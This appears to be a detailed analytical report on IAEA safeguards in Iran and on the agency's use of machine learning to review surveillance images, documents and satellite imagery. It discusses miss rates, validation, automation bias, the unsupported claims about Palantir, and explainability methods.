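The sponsors told governors that the Board had a "mandatory obligation" to report non-compliance, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They also said the Board had properly postponed the report several times to give Iran a chance to change course. This amounts to a compromise in the old argument over whether the Board "shall" or "may" report, since it means the Board must report but can choose when. Almost 15 months passed between the finding and the report, compared with less than five in 2005–2006.

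Support grew from 19 votes in November 2025 to 23 in September 2026. The Board's membership normally changes only after its September meeting, so probably the same 35 states voted each time and at least four of them switched to supporting the sponsors. Neither the June 2026 resolution nor the report behind it contains new evidence about the four locations. The record of refused access had grown longer, and any government could understand it without a technical adviser.

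### The position in November 2026

Grossi's next report, dated 13 November 2026, drew attention to an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's "exact location" or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran had not shown inspectors the design plans, according to CNA's article of the same title (2026).

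The agency had offered in February to examine the design at Iran's atomic energy headquarters in Tehran instead of at the plant. In November it again suggested a gradual approach, urging Iran to take "incremental steps" towards inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" when the Board met on 19 November. Inspectors had still not returned to any of the plants bombed in June 2025.

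## Machine review of surveillance images

Inspectors lost their cameras in Iran, but elsewhere the IAEA's cameras produce more images than inspectors can comfortably examine. The IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). At some plants, machine learning now helps select which images a person examines.

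### What the cameras record

The cameras record places through which nuclear material could leave, such as the ponds that hold used fuel and the route from there to storage. They usually take still pictures at regular intervals short enough that a heavy item appears in several pictures as it moves. A camera that takes one picture every five minutes produces 8,640 in a 30-day month.

Inspectors review surveillance footage to check that the recorded activities match the state's declarations and to look for signs of diversion. The IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop*, a report on a 2020 meeting, notes that most of the footage is static. *Using Deep Machine Learning to Conduct Object-Based Identification and Motion Detection* (Cui, Gastelum and colleagues, 2018), a paper by researchers from two US national laboratories, describes the older review software. The software could detect a change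 of scene, a black image or a missing scene. But a change of scene might be caused by a fuel container or by a worker walking past, so inspectors still had to review the images themselves. At some plants they spent several working days on one month of video, according to *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*.

Transfers of used fuel into dry storage were among the most time-consuming activities to review. The fuel travels in a heavy shielded container called a cask. A single transfer can take one to two weeks, and inspectors have to follow the cask from one camera's view to the next through a hall full of people, cranes and other containers.

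### From movement to objects

A model that recognises casks need not flag a worker walking past. Cui and colleagues retrained a model that already recognised everyday objects, using a few hundred pictures of drums and other containers at their own test sites. They used drums in place of casks because confidentiality rules limit access to pictures from real plants.

IAEA staff later tested a model on real surveillance images. Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*, reported a "mean average precision" of 92.9% for finding casks in a set of 475 images. This does not mean that the model missed 7.1% of the casks. The score combines two quantities:

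precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

recall = true alarms / (true alarms + missed events)

Suppose a camera records 100 relevant movements, and a model flags 110 events, of which 98 are relevant. The model's precision is 98/110, or 89%. Its recall is 98%, so its miss rate is 2%. Mean average precision summarises the trade-off between precision and recall as the alarm threshold changes, averaged over the types of object. It also depends on how accurately the model outlines each object, which matters little to an inspector who only needs to know whether a cask moved.

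### Training a model for one camera

Plants differ so much in layout and equipment that a model trained at one may work badly at another. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre therefore built a tool, the Next Generation Model Trainer, that lets inspectors train their own models. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool. Staff of the IAEA and of the Commission department that runs Euratom safeguards, the European Union's nuclear inspection system, co-wrote the paper.

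The tool produces a separate model for each camera and each area of interest. Each model has two parts. A large vision model, which other developers have already trained on general images, turns a picture into a list of numbers that describe its contents. A small classifier then uses those numbers to decide whether the picture shows relevant activity. Inspectors train only the classifier, so they need far fewer examples. Training of this kind generally works as follows:

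1. The inspector chooses an area in the camera's view and labels a few pictures as relevant or irrelevant.
2. The software copies each label to pictures that look very similar, a step known as label propagation.
3. It trains the classifier on all the labelled pictures.
4. It picks out further pictures whose labels would be most useful, often those the classifier finds hardest to sort, and the inspector labels them. This is active learning.
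5. The inspector and the software repeat the process until the results are good enough.

Inspectors do the labelling because the images are too sensitive to send to an outside company, according to *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance*, in which Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues describe an earlier version of the system. Doing the labelling themselves also gives inspectors control over what the model learns.

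If active learning concentrates on pictures the classifier is uncertain about, it can miss those the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. For example, a container of an unfamiliar shape might produce numbers much like those for an empty floor, and the software might then not show it to the inspector. Label propagation can make this worse by copying one mistaken label to many pictures.

Casado-Coscolla and colleagues tested the tool in a validation campaign at the inspectorates. The Joint Research Centre's *The JRC explains* (2026) reports that the tool can reduce the number of events needing focused manual review over six months from 700 to 11, or by 98%. Review time probably falls by less, since an inspector can dismiss an obvious false alarm faster than she can examine a real transfer.

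The Joint Research Centre adds that the tool still spots "everything that matters", but its public explanation gives no figure for missed events. The reduction in workload doesn't show how many events the tool misses, because a program that never flagged anything would reduce the work by 100%. The classifier flags a picture when its score passes a threshold, so raising the threshold reduces the number of events to review but increases the risk of missing one. A reader therefore needs figures for both workload reduction and missed events, measured at the same threshold.

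### What is in use and what is on trial

By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised its own deep-learning analysis at seven plants in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. At CANDU plants, which use a Canadian reactor design, the models track spent-fuel casks. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) reports that they were far more accurate in tests than the usual motion detection. The models run on dedicated servers and analyse images that the cameras transmit. Inspectors see the flagged events in their review program, which can also fill in a report template with a list of relevant activities. Inspectors still interpret each event, but a prefilled list might lead a hurried inspector to look less closely for anything else.

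Euratom inspectors are introducing the Joint Research Centre's tool at plants across the European Union. In 2025 the IAEA planned to add the tool to its own review program, alongside the object detection it already used.

Other methods are at an earlier stage. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the US laboratory PNNL that lets reviewers search footage by typing a description. It uses multimodal models, which handle both text and images. The team tried it at a training exercise, processing the images overnight and presenting the results on the last day. Participants liked the text search, but their approval does not show that it is accurate. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a report on a workshop in January 2025, lists using multimodal models to detect unexpected movements as an idea to explore. It also says that AI cannot replace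 inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions.

### When the model flags a picture, and when it flags nothing

If the model flags a picture of a cask leaving a pond on a night for which the state declared no transfer, the inspector can check the picture without relying on the software. The staff can show it to the state's officials and, if the matter becomes serious, to the Board. The picture would be equally good evidence if an inspector had found it by chance.

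The state might respond to such a picture by saying that the cask was empty and on its way to be repaired, and inspectors could then examine the cask. The state might also call the picture a fake, as North Korea did with the satellite images in 1993. But this picture would come from the IAEA's own camera, so the agency could explain how it had protected the image since the camera took it.

Suppose the model flags nothing for six months, and nobody looks at the unflagged pictures. The Secretariat would then be relying partly on the lack of flags when it reports that it found no sign of diversion, and it would have no picture to show a governor as evidence. Explaining why the software passed over each picture would hardly help, because somebody would have to look at the pictures to check the explanations. The lack of flags is strong evidence only if the model's miss rate is low.

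The inspected state has no reason to contest a clean result. Any challenge would probably come from another government that suspects the state, but that government normally has no access to the footage, so its governor could question only the method. If the agency has kept the images, however, inspectors can review them again when a new suspicion arises, whereas nobody can take new dust samples from a demolished building.

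Inspectors also miss things, and they are probably less attentive by their third day of watching an empty hall. A fair test would therefore compare the model's miss rate with the inspectors' on the same footage. The model may well do better, which would strengthen the yearly conclusion, but a government that doubts the model is better would need to see both rates.

### Misses with a common cause

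Even an accurate miss rate is not enough to work out how likely a diversion is to go unnoticed. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misses 2% of relevant events, and that a diversion requires three movements in view of the camera: bringing in an empty container, loading it and taking it away. One flag would be enough for inspectors to start asking questions, so the software fails only if it misses all three. If the misses are independent, the chance of that is:

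0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008

If a model misses 2% of events and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that it misses all of three movements is 8 in a million. Suppose instead that the model works perfectly in good light and misses everything in poor light, which occurs 2% of the time. It still misses 2% of events overall, but if all three movements happen in the same light, the chance that it misses all of them is 2 in 100, or 2,500 times as high.

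Real models would probably fall somewhere between these cases. Let c be the chance that the light is poor throughout the diversion, and r the model's miss rate in good light. Then:

overall miss rate = c + (1 − c)r

chance of missing all three = c + (1 − c)r³

Keeping the overall miss rate at 2% gives these results:

| Share of all misses that poor light causes | Chance of missing all three movements |
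|---|---|
| None | 8 in a million |
| One tenth | About 2,000 in a million |
| Half | About 10,000 in a million |
| All | 20,000 in a million |

Even if poor light causes only a tenth of the misses, it raises the chance of missing the whole diversion about 250-fold. A governor who knew only that the model missed 2% of events could not tell which row applied.

A second model helps most if it fails under different conditions from the first. Running the Joint Research Centre's classifier alongside the IAEA's would catch some errors that only one of them makes, but both would be working from the same dark images. A seal on the container or a radiation detector at the door does not depend on the lighting.

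The calculation also assumes that the diversion happens at a random time, but a state would have no reason to choose the time at random. The plant's operator controls the lights, so if he knew that the model failed in poor light, he could dim the hall for all three movements, and the chance of missing them would rise from 2% to nearly 100%. A check for black images would catch a complete blackout but perhaps not a dim hall. The operator could also use a container unlike any in the training pictures. A speaker from the self-driving car industry told the IAEA workshop in 2020 that algorithms still have difficulty telling an anomaly from a harmless new kind of behaviour.

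### What validation would have to show

A test has to use events that played no part in training. Two surveillance images taken a few minutes apart can be almost identical, so if one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the model can pass by recognising a scene it has already seen. The test should use different fuel transfers, preferably from a later period. In their experiment with stand-in casks, Cui and colleagues used the full set of images for both training and testing. This was reasonable for their purpose of checking whether the software worked at all, but it could not show how often the model would miss a new event.

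The test also has to include enough events, and relevant events are rare. If a model catches all n events in a test, the testers can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below m when:

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − m)

Showing that the miss rate is below 2% would take 149 relevant events without a miss. Eleven would show only that the rate is below about 24%. The Joint Research Centre's example had 11 flagged events in six months. At that pace, collecting 149 would take almost seven years, even if every flagged event was relevant. Combining results from many cameras would be faster, but each camera has its own model, so a good average could hide a few bad models.

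Inspectors could speed this up by staging events. They could ask an operator to move empty casks in dim light, partly behind a crane, or in an unusual container, and count how many movements the model flagged. They could also add artificial objects to real footage. The nuclear power industry does something similar when it trains models to find flaws in reactor components. According to EPRI Journal (2025), the magazine of a US research institute for electric utilities, developers supplemented data from cancelled and decommissioned components with virtual flaws. Staged and artificial events cover only the tricks the testers think of, so the people who design them should include some who did not build the model and are trying to defeat it.

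Testers should count the movements a model detects as well as the pictures. A model that flags only one in ten pictures of a movement may still detect the movement, while a high score on individual pictures may come from a few long, easy transfers. Testers should also report misses separately for each lighting condition, camera angle and type of container, to find out whether the misses have a common cause.

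Validation applies only to the version of the model that testers examined. According to EPRI Journal, the model for reactor components does not keep learning during use. A tool that makes retraining easy needs a rule for when inspectors must retest the model. An old test result may also no longer hold if the plant changes, such as when the operator repaints the hall or installs new lamps.

### Random checks of the discarded pictures

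Inspectors can keep testing a model in use by checking a random sample of the events it discards, but a small sample is unlikely to catch one particular diversion. In the Joint Research Centre's example, the tool leaves 689 of the 700 events without focused review. If three of those 689 belonged to a diversion, checking 69 at random would give a 27% chance of finding at least one. The highest detection level the IAEA uses when it samples stored items is 90%. To reach that level, inspectors would have to check more than half of the 689 events and would lose much of the time they had saved.

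Random checks are more useful for estimating the miss rate. Suppose that the models at many plants discard 100,000 events in a year, and that inspectors check 10,000 of these at random and find four that were relevant. That suggests the models missed about 40 relevant events in all. If they correctly flagged another 1,960, they missed about 40 out of 2,000, or 2%. The estimate is rough because the inspectors found only four misses. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 5%, which more checks would narrow.

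A random sample includes pictures that the classifier wrongly treats as easy, which active learning would leave out. Inspectors could check a larger share of the pictures taken in poor light, or when a radiation detector recorded something, as long as they corrected for this when calculating the overall rate. The plant's operator should not be able to predict which pictures the inspectors will choose.

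Reviewers who expect to find nothing may stop paying attention. The IAEA could measure how often they miss a movement by mixing in images known to show one, without telling them which ones. A second team could separately review part of the same sample to test whether the result is reproducible. The Secretariat could then give the Board the estimated miss rate and its margin of error without releasing any footage or revealing the conditions in which the model fails.

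## Machine analysis of text and satellite images

Camera footage comes from a known place and can be compared with a schedule of declared transfers, but the search for undeclared work has no such starting point. Staff look through scientific papers, trade records, news reports and satellite images for anything that does not fit a state's declarations, and what they find affects what they ask the state. Egypt's case began when staff noticed some published papers.

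The IAEA now collects more material than anyone could read, so software helps choose which items an analyst sees. The IAEA (2018) reported that new software had raised the number of pieces of open-source information it gathered from tens of thousands a year to 140 million. The agency also acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, according to Xinhua.

### Sorting documents by relevance

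A text classifier gives each document a score for how likely it is to matter. Building one usually involves four steps:

1. Analysts label a set of documents as relevant or irrelevant.
2. The software turns each document into a list of numbers, x. It may count words, or use a language model that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings.
3. It finds the weights, w, and the constant, b, that best separate the two groups.
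4. It scores each new document with a formula such as the one below, and passes on those above a threshold.

score = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here w·x is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. The score always lies between 0 and 1. If the numbers are word counts, an analyst can see from the weights, for instance, that "fluorination" raised the score. Numbers from a language model have no such plain meaning. In STR-406, its report on the January 2025 workshop, the IAEA suggests considering smaller and more transparent models for this kind of task.

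Relevant documents are rare, which makes even a good classifier hard to use. Suppose 14,000 of the 140 million items matter. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest would flag 13,300 relevant items and about 1.4 million irrelevant ones. Analysts might raise the threshold until only 20,000 items remained, but if 8,400 of these were relevant, they would miss the other 5,600 relevant items.

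Those 5,600 would probably not be a random selection. A classifier trained mostly on English papers may do worse with Korean or Persian ones, so two states doing the same undeclared work could face different questions because their scientists publish in different languages. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (STR-410, 2026) lists needs for which the agency seeks outside support, including a better ability to process multilingual information. The agency wants this to work on its secure network, which has no connection to the internet.

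### Language models that retrieve documents

A classifier only sorts documents. A language model can also answer questions about them, but it may invent an answer that sounds plausible. Retrieval-augmented generation reduces this risk by giving the model source documents to work from:

1. The software divides the documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, d.
2. It turns the analyst's question into a similar list, q.
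3. It measures how closely each passage matches the question, often with the formula below.
4. It gives the language model the question and the closest passages, perhaps ten of them.
5. The model writes an answer that refers to those passages.

similarity = (q·d)/(|q| × |d|)

Each list is treated as an arrow, and the vertical bars stand for the arrow's length. The result is 1 when the two arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

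The analyst can open each cited passage and check whether it supports the answer, but the citations only help her check what the model used. Suppose she asks whether a state's scientists have published work on uranium metal, and the only relevant passage ranks eleventh when the model uses the top ten. The model might answer that they have not, even though all ten of its citations are accurate. The IAEA acknowledges in STR-406 that systems of this kind have trouble "Knowing When You Don't Know".

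A similarity score also does not show how many of the matching passages come from independent sources. Ten passages may all match the question because ten websites copied the same article. The Secretariat faced a similar difficulty with the Iranian documents, since governments that agreed with each other might have shared a source.

A knowledge graph could help with this. It stores people, companies, plants and documents as points, and the relationships between them as links. If the links include which article cites which, an analyst can trace ten reports back to one source. STR-406 recommends examining whether such graphs reduce factual errors. The graphs can also mislead, because a link between a pump supplier and a nuclear institute looks significant even if the supplier also serves every waterworks in the country.

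### Finding changes in satellite images

Change-detection software compares pictures of the same place taken at different times. In the simplest version, it aligns two images so that each pixel covers the same patch of ground, corrects for differences in light, and subtracts one from the other. It flags a pixel if:

|I₂ − I₁| > kσ

I₁ and I₂ are the pixel's brightness in the earlier and later images, σ (sigma) is how much the difference usually varies when nothing on the ground has changed, and k sets how large a difference must be to count as a change.

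If k, the threshold in standard deviations, is 3 and the variation follows a normal distribution, the software flags about 0.27% of unchanged pixels. In an image of 100 million pixels, that is about 270,000 false alarms. The software can remove most of them by keeping only clusters of flagged pixels. But if each pixel is half a metre wide, a roof vent one metre across covers only about four pixels, so the software may discard it too.

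Machine-learning models compare shapes and textures as well as brightness. Developers train them on pairs of images in which people have marked the real changes, so the models can learn to ignore shadows, snow and growing crops. This training also makes it harder to explain why a model ignored another change.

When the software finds a change, other people can easily check it, because the analyst has two dated images and a governor's technical adviser may be able to buy images of the same place. The comparison of water pipes at Dair Alzour was evidence of this kind. Software could have detected the new pipe, but an analyst had to know Syria's explanation to see why the pipe mattered.

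The software also depends on somebody having acquired the images. If the agency had spread its 2,800 images evenly over the 191 states where it did fieldwork in 2025, it would have had about 15 for each. It probably acquires far more images of some places than others, and where it has none, the lack of an alert is no evidence either way about what is happening there.

### What the IAEA uses and what it still wants

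In STR-406, the IAEA reports that AI already helps staff identify and prioritise open-source information. It is less clear how far other tools have progressed. *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude, 2024) describes several tools that the agency's information division was developing. STR-410 lists further capabilities that the IAEA still wanted to build or improve in January 2026.

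| Tool | Where it enters State evaluation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting open-source documents | Before analysts decide what to read | In use by January 2025 |
| Change detection in satellite images | Before analysts choose which sites to study | In development in 2024; better change detection in large volumes of data sought in 2026 |
| Matching particles from samples with a global sample database | When staff interpret laboratory results | In development in 2024 |
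| Language models that retrieve source documents | When analysts search a country's file | Discussed at the 2025 workshop, with no report of regular use |
| Alerts about significant changes in a state's nuclear industry | When staff decide whether to revise their analysis of routes to a bomb | Sought in 2026 |
| Further support tools for State evaluation | During the evaluation group's work | Sought in 2026 |

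The particle database warrants the same caution as the text tools. If each comparison has a 1 in 10,000 probability of a chance match, software that compares a particle with 100,000 records will produce about ten chance matches. A match is therefore much weaker evidence when software has tried every source on file than when staff have tested one suspected source.

STR-410 also introduces SGAi (Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification), an initiative to find uses for AI and deploy it, mainly to make safeguards more efficient. It includes "policies, procedures and governance" to keep that use responsible. A related project would bring data from different sources into one platform. The agency's regular budget pays for core work such as inspections, but new capabilities depend heavily on money, staff and equipment that governments and others volunteer. An accused state may therefore ask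 which governments paid for a tool and whose experts built it.

The IAEA's *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026 / Scientific Programme* (2026), as it stood in February, lists the topics for the agency's November 2026 symposium. They include the deployment of AI, under innovation, and the "operational oversight and lifecycle management of AI tools", under resilience. The programme does not set rules for either.

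### The limits the IAEA has stated

The IAEA states its position most directly in STR-406, which says that AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions" and that people must check AI outputs. The IAEA accepts that a model's decisions may not always be fully explainable, but says it is "crucial" that such systems and their outputs "remain rigorously validated".

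STR-406 summarizes a workshop, and its disclaimer attributes the report's views to the participants. The IAEA said it would use the results to inform internal policies. STR-410, published a year later, promises policies for AI but does not set out their content. It also does not repeat STR-406's sentence about conclusions, so a governor who wanted to hold the Secretariat to that sentence would have to rely on a workshop report.

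The word "cannot" is also ambiguous. It could mean that AI is unable to recommend conclusions, which may change as models improve, or that staff must not let it, a rule that better models would not affect. STR-406 elsewhere mentions the need to "maintain human control" of findings and conclusions, so the agency probably meant it as a rule.

The workshop participants' conclusion that AI "does not reason but generates patterns from data" is already out of date. Newer models can work through long problems in mathematics and programming step by step, and could probably write a persuasive argument about a country's nuclear programme. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, but nobody has a similar way to check whether an unexplained building is used for uranium work. The participants' warning about invented answers still applies, and an error in a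 well-argued text may be harder to notice.

As with surveillance footage, validation matters most for what the software discards, since staff cannot check 140 million items one by one.

### Whether a person really decides

Under the procedure described earlier, the Secretariat's staff evaluate the information and the Director General approves the conclusion. Software that only ranks documents does not change this, but it can still affect the result because staff can only weigh the information they have.

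Several layers of review help less than they seem to. If five reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of spotting a mistake in a file, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. But if an important paper never reached the file, all five may approve the file with no chance of noticing the omission.

A classifier might miss a document that would have cleared the state. Analysts who label documents as relevant are likely to choose those about uranium, centrifuges or suspicious purchases. Iran said that the site at Varamin had produced sodium sulphate. An old newspaper article about a salt factory there would have supported Iran's account, but if it didn't mention anything nuclear, a classifier trained on nuclear documents would probably have ranked it very low. The state can supply such an article itself if the Secretariat asks a specific enough question. Once the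 state has given an explanation, staff could also run a separate search for documents related to it.

People may also give too much weight to the software's recommendations, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, these students missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students with only the instruments. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, about two thirds of the students followed it.

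Automation bias affects professionals too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers chose the right category in 82% of cases when the suggested rating was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

Neither experiment involved safeguards staff, who have months to study a country and colleagues to argue with, so the effect may be smaller among them. Accepting software's advice can also be sensible if the software is usually better than the person. But the students stopped looking for themselves and missed what the aid had missed, which is close to what worries critics of document sorting.

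In a later experiment, Skitka and her colleagues found that people made fewer of these errors when they were accountable for their accuracy. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting a computer's advice, for example by giving their own answer first. These designs reduced excessive reliance more than showing an explanation did, although participants liked them less. An explanation can make a wrong suggestion more convincing.

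The Secretariat could apply this fairly easily. An analyst could judge a document or a pair of images and record her reasons before seeing the software's score. A colleague who has not seen the score could then judge the same item. For an important question, someone could search the original collection for innocent explanations without using the ranking. These steps take time, so the Secretariat would have to reserve them for questions that might lead to a special report to the Board. A working group reporting to an IAEA meeting in 2021 already recommended studying "how best to merge AI outputs with human perception and experience", according to the IAEA's *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification*.

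### The claim about Palantir and the Iran report

After Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, several writers claimed that software had produced the IAEA's case against the country. An essay published by the Ron Paul Institute asserted that data from "Palantir's Mosaic platform" shaped the IAEA's report of 31 May. Palantir is a US company that sells data-analysis software to customers including armed forces and intelligence agencies. Transcend Media Service's *The Key Nuclear Allegation That Started the Iran-Israeli War* made a similar claim and credited the website DD Geopolitics. Klarenberg's *The IAEA's MOSAIC weapon* (2025) referred to "speculation" about the tool. PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025) said that Palantir had "apparently" played a role in the report. By March 2026, Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026) had stated as fact that Palantir informed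 the assessments that led to the strikes.

Details that recur in these accounts, such as the $50 million price and the 400 million data objects, appear in Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* (2018). Citing officials and IAEA documents, Bloomberg reported that Palantir's software was at the analytical core of the agency's Mosaic platform. The software mapped connections between people, places and nuclear material, and helped the agency plan and justify unscheduled inspections. The article is good evidence that the IAEA used Palantir's software in 2018, but it cannot show how the agency wrote a report seven years later.

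The later accounts also changed some of what Bloomberg had reported. Byline Times connects the 400 million objects with the monitoring of Iran, but Bloomberg's figure was for the whole world. MOSAIC (Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology) was also much more than a Palantir product. The IAEA described it as a €41 million project in which 150 in-house professionals developed more than 20 applications. That was roughly $50 million at the time, so the price that Transcend Media Service gives for an AI system seems to be the cost of the whole modernisation. Abazi and Coyne (2018) wrote in *The Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology (MOSAIC)* that the project replaced 20-year-old mainframe technology with custom applications.

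According to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), an AI-written summary of his remarks, Grossi said that AI helps to filter and order information, that inspectors draw the conclusions, and that the agency does not blindly follow an AI platform's conclusions. At a briefing on 29 October 2025, he rejected the idea that an IAEA report had led to a war and said the report contained "nothing fundamentally different" from earlier ones (UNifeed's *UN / IAEA Grossi Presser* (2025)). Iran, however, considered several of the report's claims new.

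No reliable source supports the allegation that Palantir's software shaped the report's conclusions. Much of the evidence came from laboratories, site visits and documents supplied by other governments, and the Secretariat had been asking about the four locations since 2019. Iran did not blame software in its formal reply, which the IAEA circulated.

Staff may still have used software to find or organise some of the material. Andreas Persbo, then head of Vertic, a London organisation that advises governments on verification, told Bloomberg in 2018 that a false assumption fed into such a system without a proper qualifier would produce a false result. GOV/2025/25 does not identify any items that software selected, so a governor could not tell whether this concern applied to the Iran file.

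## Proposals for testing and explaining machine outputs

Governors who suspect that software helped build a case need a way to check what it did. Researchers, most of them at US government laboratories, have proposed models that come with explanations, certified procedures for managing models, models simple enough to read, and tests thorough enough to make an explanation unnecessary. Most of these proposals date from before 2025, and later experiments have shown how well some of the underlying techniques work.

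### What the laboratories proposed

In *Explainable AI* (2021), published by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), the scientist Mark Greaves argued that data on weapons programmes are scarce, so a model's training will have gaps. He said people therefore need explanations of its outputs so that they can correct it with their own expertise. PNNL's *Decoding the “Black Box” of AI to Tackle National Security Concerns* (2021) described a program that seemed to tell huskies from wolves but failed on new photographs. It had learned to recognise the setting, because most of the husky pictures came from indoors and most of the wolf pictures from outdoors. Greaves said that even when a system had been right 99 times out of 100, his team wanted to know which factors it had used and how it had weighted them.

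*Establishing Ethical Guidelines for Applying Artificial Intelligence to IAEA Safeguards*, by Murphy and Barr, focuses on the organisation that runs the model rather than the model itself. Murphy worked at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant, and Barr at PNNL. They adapted criteria from an Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers certification scheme covering transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. For each, the scheme sets goals and describes the evidence that would show whether an organisation meets them.

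In September 2022, 15 specialists applied the criteria to an imaginary system set in 2031. It would trace vehicles in satellite video back to where they came from, look up those places in public records, scientific papers and social media, and estimate how likely it was that a state had diverted material. The specialists expected states to worry about false accusations, unjustified bias, the handling of their data and who would be accountable. They wanted a person to check the system for bias periodically and the IAEA to be able to correct any bias found. They also worried that the system might confuse people who share a name.

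All 15 participants came from the US Department of Energy's side, so nobody from a country that might face such an accusation took part. The criteria concern how the agency manages a system, not whether a particular output is correct. The agency could meet all of them and still flag the wrong building, although its records of bias checks would give the accused state something specific to question.

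In *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning and Trust*, Schanfein and Rynes (2022) of Idaho National Laboratory addressed the risk that an adversary could alter data that instruments at nuclear plants send remotely to the IAEA. They proposed testing an algorithm's decisions over time to verify that it still works properly and produces trustworthy data. One way to do this would be to mix in test items with known answers. These can reveal faulty software, whereas a digital signature can show only that nobody has changed a message since the instrument signed it. However, an attacker who recognises the test items could make sure that the software gets them right.

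Another option is to avoid models that need a separate explanation. *Applied machine learning for next generation nuclear safeguards*, by Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues, describes traditional safeguards as "interpretable and proven" and data-driven methods as sometimes better but hard for operators to interpret. A simple model might give a building two points for a new ventilation stack and three for a shielded room, and flag it at five. The state could then argue that a stack deserves only one point. According to the IAEA workshop of January 2025, smaller models sometimes perform better on specific tasks. But, as with the text classifiers, people can interpret a model's weights only if its inputs have a plain meaning.

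### Tracing an output to its inputs

PNNL has since applied an explanation technique to a task close to safeguards, identifying radioactive isotopes from the gamma rays a sample emits. Each isotope produces peaks at particular energies. In *Improving Peak-Based Nuclide Identification in HPGe γ-Spectrometry with Machine Learning and SHAP*, Emmons, Truax and colleagues (2026) used about 1,600 spectra to develop models that recognise 65 isotopes, and examined which peaks led to each answer.

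They used SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), a form of feature attribution, which divides an output among the inputs that produced it:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here f(x) is the model's output for one sample, φ₀ (phi) is its average output for a set of background samples, and every other φ is the share credited to one of the M inputs. To calculate these shares, the software adds the inputs one at a time, in different orders, and averages how much each one changes the output.

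Niobium-97, for example, decays quickly and usually appears only where its parent, zirconium-97, is also present. Suppose a model gives niobium-97 a probability of 0.10 on average, 0.60 if it has only the niobium peak, 0.30 if it has only the zirconium peak, and 0.90 if it has both. The niobium peak adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.55. The zirconium peak adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its share is 0.25. The two shares and the average probability of 0.10 add up to 0.90.

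Emmons and colleagues found that their models relied on the zirconium peak to identify niobium-97, as a physicist would. The results were less straightforward for cadmium-109, whose main peak is close to an X-ray from lead. A model built from decision trees identified cadmium mainly from the size of that peak compared with its neighbours. A neural network reached the same answer but relied more on chemically similar isotopes in the sample.

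An accused state could ask which of these reasons was the right one. Both may work on the laboratory's own samples, many of which chemists had processed to isolate particular elements, but cadmium might appear with different isotopes in a sample prepared another way. The models did miss cadmium in some newer samples where silver isotopes were more active, a combination found in fewer than 10 of the 1,600 original spectra. The model in the husky example also went wrong by relying on the surroundings, but here the surroundings are often informative, so only an expert can judge when the model should use them.

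SHAP's shares add up even when the model's answer is wrong. They also depend on the background samples, so two analysts who choose different samples can explain the same output differently.

### Heat maps and stand-in models

For images, developers often show an explanation as a heat map, which colours the pixels that most influenced the model. Many of these maps use gradients, which measure how much the model's score would change if a pixel changed slightly. A gradient can mislead when the score is already near its maximum, because a small change to even an important pixel then makes little difference. *SINAPSE* (2026), which describes a model that distinguishes neutrons from gamma rays, prefers SHAP because gradient-based maps have not been robust in some settings.

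A heat map viewed on its own can also give the false impression that a model has interpreted a signal correctly. *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (Anderson, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) describes work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory on spectrograms, which are pictures of how a signal's frequencies change over time. Experts expected a good model to focus on vertical stripes. A general image model sometimes produced heat maps with exactly that pattern, but it had classified the pictures as "curtains".

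Oak Ridge also tried to make explanations steadier by adding random noise inside the network. Anderson and colleagues report that this greatly improved robustness, and that accuracy rose from 84.4% to 87.5% in one test. All their percentages are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each test used as few as 32 signals. If so, the network gave only one more correct answer in that test.

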